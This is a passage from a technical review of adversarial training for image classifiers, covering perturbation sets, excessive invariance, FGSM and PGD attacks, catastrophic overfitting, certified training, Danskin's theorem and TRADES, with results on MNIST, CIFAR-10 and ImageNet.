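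The loss of accuracy was much larger on MNIST. MSD reached 58.4% on the union, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG, but its ℓ∞ accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the network trained only on the ℓ∞ ball. MAX and AVG were also hard to train. Only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for MAX gave more than 40% accuracy on the MNIST union, whereas about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%.

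### Sets that are too large

The objective keeps the label y fixed while the image changes, so a large enough S requires the model to give wrong answers. This makes it risky to choose a generous S just because the attacker's budget is uncertain. The extreme case is a budget above 0.5, which allows uniformly grey images. At smaller budgets, training may succeed in teaching the model to ignore changes that should alter its answer.

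Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by looking for small changes that turn one digit into another. For each test image, their program took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then moved the original towards that match as far as the perturbation limits allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

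At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, people saw a different digit in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the hand-edited ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. So the usual budget includes images whose correct label has changed.

On the successful images at 0.3, a network with standard training agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, while a network trained adversarially at 0.3 always kept the old digit, as it had been trained to do. The samples are small, but other robust models also agreed with people less often than the standard network did, and agreement was lower among adversarially trained networks that had been trained with larger perturbation budgets.

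A certificate proves that no perturbation in the set changes a model's answer, so it does not help when a perturbation changes the label people would give the image. Tramèr and colleagues examined a published model with a proof of at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, because its accuracy figure is based on the original labels.

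Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white, so the dataset may contain no images like the altered ones. A model can also rely on features that happen to work on MNIST. The number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 don't change it, but a person would never identify an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved the models' agreement with people, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

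*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of this work, uses a linear map to explain why fixing excessive sensitivity need not fix excessive invariance. The map's largest and smallest singular values are the most and the least it can stretch a small change in the input. The largest is high when the map is too sensitive in some directions, and the smallest is near zero when the map barely responds in some directions. The two values can vary independently, so lowering the largest does not raise the smallest.

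The same difficulty affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird plainly recognisable. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that is robust only to smaller changes may still react to the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. The common limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are well below that, so the MNIST figures do not carry over directly.

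Replacing the norm with another distance would fully solve this problem only if the new distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could then classify every new image without error by keeping a single labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. The objection to norm balls therefore applies to some degree to any distance that doesn't solve the classification task, though it may apply less to some distances than to others.

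### Unforeseen perturbations

Attackers can also warp an image, shift its colours, or add snow or compression artefacts. These changes can be large in every norm and still leave the subject easily recognisable. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against six kinds of attack not used in training. On their scale, a network scores 100 against an attack if it does as well as networks trained on that attack.

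Standard training gave an average score of 14.0. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 (on the scale from 0 to 255) raised this to 42.3, so some robustness carries over to other attacks. But raising the budget to 32 lowered the average to 31.8. Testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline, because the score against them rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the paper in 2023 with a larger collection of attacks, eight of which form the main test. Each attack uses gradients to adjust the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the direction in which each part of the image bends. The team used a study with human participants to check that the images kept their meaning. The last column below shows average accuracy over the eight attacks, and all figures are percentages.

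| ImageNet model | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

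Adversarial training clearly helps ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the ℓ2-trained version does better than the ℓ∞-trained one. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which the ℓ∞ attack defeats on every image, withstands the unforeseen attacks more often than any of the three ResNet-50 versions. It is a newer and larger network with more pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but ℓ∞ accuracy poorly predicts the accuracy against unforeseen attacks in the last column. An average can also hide large differences between attacks. For example, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 23.9% against overlaid wood-grain patterns but 0.7% against coloured polygons.

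Kaufmann and colleagues found some evidence that perceptual distances are useful even when imperfect. On a 100-class subset, the best norm-based training reached 22.6% accuracy on unforeseen attacks. Training that bounded the adversary by an estimate of visual similarity, taken from the internal activity of an image classifier, reached 26.2%. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes updating a model as new kinds of attack are discovered.

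Robustness also depends on choices that do not appear in the min-max formula. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, loss, training procedure and dataset. All the training used ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and the tests added ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. When computing power for the final training was limited, adversarially pretrained networks did better.

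### Robust models and human categories

If adversarial training taught models to see roughly as people do, the models should agree with people on images well outside the norm ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this prediction with four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under a strong attack at that budget, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

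The researchers formed all six possible pairs of models. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently placed in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 168 images each, so ten people judged each image.

Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it and another model disagree. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on images that all ten people agreed on.

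Each image pitted two models against each other and a person could side with only one, so the four models' scores had to average about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that people consistently sided with one model, but it did not. According to the researchers' simulation, a model that matched human judgement would have scored about 86%.

Images designed to make other models disagree give a fairer measure of the general gap between models and people. The four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, models that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people.

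These results don't contradict the adversarial training objective, which places no constraint on the generated images because they did not have to lie near any photograph. The study also did not test whether adversarial training brings a model's categories closer to people's, since it included no models with standard training. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that did make this comparison. When an adversarially trained model and a standard one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

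## Finding the worst perturbation during training

The worst perturbation has an exact formula for a linear classifier, but not for a neural network, whose loss as a function of the image has many separate peaks within the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that finding the highest peak is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Because training must repeat the search for every image at every update, it uses an approximate method. The loss this method finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. If the bound is far too low, training can reduce it without reducing the true maximum.

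### One step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ per pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The sum has the same form as in the linear case, so within an ℓ∞ budget it is highest when each δᵢ has full size and the same sign as gᵢ:

δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.02 and 1.5, and ε is 0.1. The attack changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise of 0.202. The second pixel moves as far as the others although it contributes only 0.002 to the rise.

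*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation, and it cut the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%. The paper took its success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. So the linear approximation finds damaging changes, but it doesn't describe the loss well between the original image and the perturbed one. FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation only if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball.

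### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ ball it works like this:

1. Set δ to a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back into the ball by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
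5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are done, and train on x + δ.

The procedure is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. In their CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel's random start is +5 and its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to +7. If the gradient stays positive, the second step would move it to +9, which clipping reduces to +8. If changes in the other pixels then make this pixel's gradient negative, the third step moves it back to +6. FGSM can't make such corrections because it takes only one step. Seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14, which is enough for most pixels to reach either −8 or +8 from their random start.

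On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. They ran the search only once per image at each update, because each image got a new random start on the next pass through the data.

Each step requires one gradient computation, so training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as standard training. When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the published CIFAR-10 code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, training took 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours.

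### 100,000 restarts

Gradient ascent on the loss from a random starting point may stop at a poor local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points around each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They tested both standard and adversarially trained networks. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

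The runs had reached different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the image. Halfway between two peaks, the loss was lower than at either but still well above its value at a random point.

This is good evidence that one run of PGD does about as well as another, which supports using a single start in training. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

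Madry et al. acknowledge that running PGD from 100,000 random starts can't rule out a rare, much higher peak. PGD reaches a given peak only if it starts in the region that leads there. If all 100,000 starts miss that region, it probably fills less than 3 parts in 100,000 of the ball, but the peak could still be any height. In high dimensions, even a wide region can fill very little of the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a region half as wide as the ball in just 20 of those directions, and as wide in the rest, fills less than a millionth of it. Restarts also don't help where the gradient is uninformative, as in the MNIST network with thresholding filters, because every run then stalls.

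Attacks from different starting points can also reach similar losses but differ in whether they cause an error. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with 40 steps, its accuracy was 93.2% with one start per image and 90.4% with 20. So for about 3 images in 100, a single start failed to produce an error that another start produced.

For very small networks, an exact solver can find perturbations that PGD missed. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with PGD and attacked them at ε = 0.1, using 50 steps and 10 restarts. Accuracy was 97.7% under this attack, but 96.7% when the solver computed it exactly, so PGD missed errors on about one image in a hundred. At ε = 0.3, the exact problem was too large to solve.

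### Label leaking

A weak search does more harm during training, because the network can adapt to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that networks trained and tested on FGSM images could be more accurate on those images than on clean ones. Accuracy under the worst perturbations cannot exceed clean accuracy, so FGSM must have failed to find them.

The paper's explanation is that FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it, so the label "leaks" into the image. The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. It also vanished when the attack took several steps, presumably because the change was then harder to predict.

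*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern. At the end of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy was 75.4% on clean images and 94.2% under FGSM, but 1.5% under ten-step PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, which Wong and colleagues had named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training at 8/255. For about 22 epochs (passes through the data), FGSM approximated PGD well, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

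A made-up example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose that, in the direction FGSM chooses, the loss rises to 3 halfway to the edge of the ball and falls back to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM measures the slope at the image and jumps straight to the edge, where the loss is 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the 3. Training on the FGSM image penalises only the loss at the edge, so the peak can remain.

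Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measurements are consistent with this explanation. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch.

Wong and colleagues found that the outcome depends on small details of the attack. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

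| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
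| Seven steps (PGD) | 2/255 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The two collapsed networks have normal clean accuracy, so a test on unperturbed images would not reveal the collapse. Wong and colleagues detected it by running PGD on a small batch of training images. Stopping training at the first sign of collapse gave 38.9% accuracy under PGD in the first case and 40.4% in the second.

### Why a random start helps

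Both collapsed networks in the table trained on perturbations at the corners of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full 8/255 (a step of 16/255 reaches a corner from any starting point). Wong and colleagues suggested that training needs perturbations from the whole ball, and that a random start provides them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner of the allowed set. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so using corner perturbations did not by itself reduce robustness.

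They argue instead that the random start works by making the perturbation smaller. After a random start, a step of 10/255 and clipping, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, with 45.4% accuracy against 45.6%, which is strong evidence that the benefit doesn't come from the randomness itself.

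It also implies that the random start only postpones the problem. In the same study, the random start raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it also delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained with a random start can still collapse but often recover, and the random start may also help here by letting the attack find a harmful direction again. Instead of a random start, the paper's experiments used a few batches of PGD training whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time, whereas the version with random starts collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

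### Repairing one-step training

Since FGSM is exact when the gradient is constant, one remedy is to keep the gradient nearly constant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty called GradAlign, which equals 1 minus the gradient alignment. It prevented collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

They also showed that the failure can occur in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks. On ImageNet, one-step training did not collapse at perturbation sizes of 2/255 or 4/255.

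Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, blame the sign function. A pixel with a tiny gradient, like the second one in the FGSM example, still changes by the full amount, and a slight change in the network's parameters can reverse its direction. Their method does not change the pixels with the smallest gradients. A variant, MultiGrad, computes the gradient from three random starts and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

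| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% |
| ZeroGrad | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| MultiGrad | 81.4% | 47.9% |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% |

Two-step PGD beats all the one-step methods here. It needs three gradient computations per update, compared with two for FGSM, so it should also take less compute than GradAlign. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training also collapses at larger perturbation budgets.

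Researchers have gone on proposing fixes. *SORA* (2026) sorts the earlier ones by whether they add randomness, penalise the loss or adapt the step size. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the attack and change the loss. Write Δ for the change that a perturbation makes to the network's scores. The cross-entropy loss after the perturbation is then at most

L(clean scores) + Δ · ∇L + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

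where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the clean scores. Training on this expression penalises any large change in the scores, even one that does little harm at the moment. It bounds the loss only at the perturbation that the attack found, so the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

Recent papers also describe what happens inside the network during the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that networks almost stop relying on features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a model give a fixed answer. This is close to the older idea of label leaking. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity, but they mostly describe the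 collapse without explaining when it happens.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network and a running average of its parameters every 100 batches. Between consecutive saves, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

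Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the whole path, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it does little to move the parameters back toward the averaged values.

The proposed fix is to test the network with PGD after every epoch and reset the parameters to their running average if robustness has dropped sharply. Pan combined this with a one-step method whose loss penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it scored 27.2%, slightly better than multi-step training,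 with about half the computation. Resets fail with plain FGSM training because the running average eventually drifts too. The method also still needs a multi-step attack to detect collapse, and a weak attack can miss it, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

### When the highest loss is not an error

Suppose the search did find the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball. Robey and colleagues object that this perturbation might still not fool the network, even if another one would. Their example compares two possible outputs of a classifier with K classes, where the first class is correct. With ten classes, it might look like this:

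- Perturbation A leads to probabilities of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for the next class and 0.10 for each of the other eight. The classifier is right, and its loss is −log 0.11 = 2.21.
- Perturbation B leads to 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for the next and 0 for the rest. The classifier is wrong, and its loss is −log 0.49 = 0.71.

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy loss can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose perturbation A spreads the probability almost evenly over all classes but leaves the correct class slightly ahead, while perturbation B gives the correct class just under one half and a single wrong class just over one half. Only B causes an error, but with three or more classes A has the higher loss, so the adversary chooses A. As the number of classes grows, the loss for A can rise without limit while the loss for B stays near 0.7. The conflict can't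 occur with two classes, because a loss above log 2 then always means an error.

These probabilities are invented, but Robey and colleagues also give a linear classifier that behaves this way. Its three scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the answer is still right and the loss is 0.97. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, which makes the answer wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. The first perturbation reduces the correct class's lead over both wrong classes, while the second reverses its lead over the third class and leaves its lead over the second unchanged.

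Their alternative attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), deals with the wrong classes one at a time. For each wrong class j it searches for the perturbation that maximises

(score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

and it then keeps the perturbation with the highest result. A positive result means that the classifier errs. If every search finds its true maximum and none is positive, no adversarial example exists in the ball. The model's parameters are still chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed images, because cross-entropy works well as a substitute for errors when the aim is to make it small. The two players now pursue different quantities, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss, and the game is not zero-sum.

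When BETA was used to attack nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. However, an older attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did equally well with the same number of steps.

BETA's advantage over PGD as a training method appeared late in training. The network trained with ten-step PGD peaked at 43.6% accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most, and ended at 39.5%. With ten-step BETA, it peaked at 44.3% and ended at 44.1%. Robey and colleagues conclude that the usual surrogate causes the late decline. The surrogate seems to do little harm before then, since the peak accuracies are so similar. BETA needs a separate search for each wrong class, or 9 searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

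A maximum loss below log 2 rules out errors, so Robey and colleagues' claim that using a surrogate in the inner problem "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong. Their objection matters when the maximum is higher, as it often is on CIFAR-10, because a high loss might come from a perturbation like A.

### Certified training

PGD, FGSM and BETA all give lower bounds on the maximum. Certified training instead computes an upper bound and minimises it. If this bound is low enough, it proves that the network is robust on the image.

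The simplest upper bounds come from interval arithmetic, which Sven Gowal and colleagues studied as a training method in 2018. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which is 0.8 for the original image. As in the linear case, the perturbation can change this value by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Another unit computes x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.4. If the network's output is the first unit minus the second, the output must lie between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

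In a full network, the same calculation continues through every layer and ends with a range for each class's score. Training then computes the cross-entropy loss using the lowest score in the correct class's range and the highest score in every other class's range. No perturbation in the ball can produce a higher loss.

The bound is safe but loose. The output in the example is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to x₁, so its true range is 0.5 to 0.7. The computed range is five times as wide because it pairs the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, although no single image produces both. In deep networks this slack can grow from layer to layer.

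Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, first released in 2017, keeps track of some of the dependencies between units. It replaces each ReLU with a convex region that contains all the unit's possible input-output pairs. Finding the worst case over these regions is a linear program, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid upper bound. These bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds but take more computation, since interval training tracks only two numbers per unit instead of one.

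Certified training also reduces accuracy. Training can lower the bound by making the network more robust or by making it simpler, which tightens the bound, but the simpler network may classify worse. In 2020, Wong and colleagues wrote that certified methods had reached networks of reasonable size but guaranteed less robustness than adversarially trained networks showed under attack. This comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because a certificate can only understate robust accuracy and an attack can only overstate it.

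## Training the parameters against the adversary

Once the attack has found a perturbation for each image, training has to change the parameters. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a set of lecture slides, breaks one update into these steps:

1. Draw a small random batch of training images.
2. For each image, hold θ fixed and search for the perturbation δ* with the highest loss, usually with PGD.
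3. Hold δ* fixed and compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move θ a small step against the average.

Apart from step 2, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on altered images. Step 3 treats δ* as a constant, although a network with different parameters would have a different worst perturbation. It therefore isn't obvious that a descent step using the gradient at a fixed δ* reduces the maximum loss, which is the aim.

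### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the highest loss on one example, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S. A theorem that Danskin published in 1966 gives the slope of φ. It requires S to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of L with respect to θ to exist everywhere and vary continuously. If only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. The right-hand side is what step 3 computes, so treating δ* as a constant causes no error.

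For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the loss is highest at δ = 0.6, where it equals 0.18. If θ falls to 0.5, the adversary switches to δ = 0.5, and the maximum loss falls by 0.055 to 0.125. If δ stayed at 0.6, the loss would fall by 0.06. The two decreases are close because the loss is nearly flat in δ around its peak, so the adversary gains little by adjusting. The difference shrinks with the square of the step in θ, so the slope with respect to θ at θ = 0.6 is 0.6 whether or not the adversary adjusts δ.

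Adversarial training of neural networks breaks the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, the ReLU function has no gradient at zero, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land exactly on such a point. Second, PGD finds only local maxima of the loss. To handle this, they consider a smaller region within S where the maximum PGD found is the highest point. The update then reduces the loss against an adversary confined to that region, though the loss may rise elsewhere in S.

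*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that allows kinks but is stricter about the search, which must find at least one perturbation that reaches the maximum. If the search falls short, the gradient at the point it finds can be zero, and training then stalls.

### When perturbations tie

When several perturbations share the highest loss, Danskin's theorem gives only a slope for each direction h in which θ might move. That slope is the largest value of h·∇L among the tied perturbations, because the one with the highest loss after the move sets the new maximum.

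From this, Mądry and colleagues derived the corollary that the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations, unless it is zero, gives a direction in which φ falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that φ rises when θ moves along the gradient, and concluded that φ must fall when θ moves the opposite way. That inference is valid for smooth functions, but at a tie φ can have a kink and may rise in both directions.

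Cevher, a co-author of that paper, gives the simplest case. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises |θ| however small the step.

In that case θ = 0 was already the minimum, so no other direction would have worked. With two parameters, the update can fail even when improvement is possible. Suppose the loss is θ₁ + 2θ₂ under perturbation A and θ₁ − 2θ₂ under perturbation B. At θ = (1, 0) both losses are 1. The table shows the effect of one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

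| Gradient used | New θ | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A only: (1, 2) | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Average of A and B: (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first update lowers the loss under A but raises the loss under B so much that the maximum loss increases. With a smaller learning rate, the maximum would still increase, but by less.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which works like the method in the second row. It collects several adversarial examples and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the weighted average of their gradients that comes closest to the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (rescaling a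 layer's values using the current batch).

PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, the usual design. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge this and add that current theory can't explain it. Cevher tells students that the lack of a descent guarantee does not seem to matter in practice, and Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training images fall steadily. Part of the reason may be that exact ties are probably rare in real networks, and that near a tie a small enough step still lowers the maximum.

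An adversary can complicate the outer problem even in a simple model. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied least-squares regression on Gaussian data with an ℓ2 adversary. With noiseless labels and no adversary, stochastic gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate moves steadily towards the solution, but no constant learning rate guarantees this once the adversary is added. Without the adversary, every error is zero at the solution, so the updates shrink to zero as the parameters approach it. An adversary can still cause errors at the solution, so updates with a constant learning rate keep disturbing the parameters.

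### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses a single loss for both parts of robust error, the clean errors and the correct answers that an adversary can flip. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each part its own surrogate loss, so that a developer can decide how much each one counts. Their method, TRADES, has the objective

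minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives for input x, and L is cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the model's outputs on the perturbed and clean images, so it penalises any perturbation that changes the output, even if the clean prediction was wrong. When the weight 1/λ on the second term is zero, the method becomes standard training. A very high weight favours a model that gives the same output for every input.

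Suppose there are two classes, and the worst perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.7 to 0.4. The first term is −log 0.7 = 0.36. The second is −0.7 log 0.4 − 0.3 log 0.6 = 0.79, and it would be 0.61 if the perturbation had changed nothing. With a weight of 6, the second term makes up most of the total.

The attack in TRADES starts from a copy of the original image with a little random noise added. Without the noise, the model's outputs for the two images would be identical and the gradient would be zero. The second term of the loss doesn't involve the label y, so training can also use unlabelled images.

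Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with different weights. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, the model gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

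With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. In the same comparison, the network published by Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under attack. A TRADES entry also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error for two classes. The ten-class version is a heuristic extension.

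### Robust overfitting

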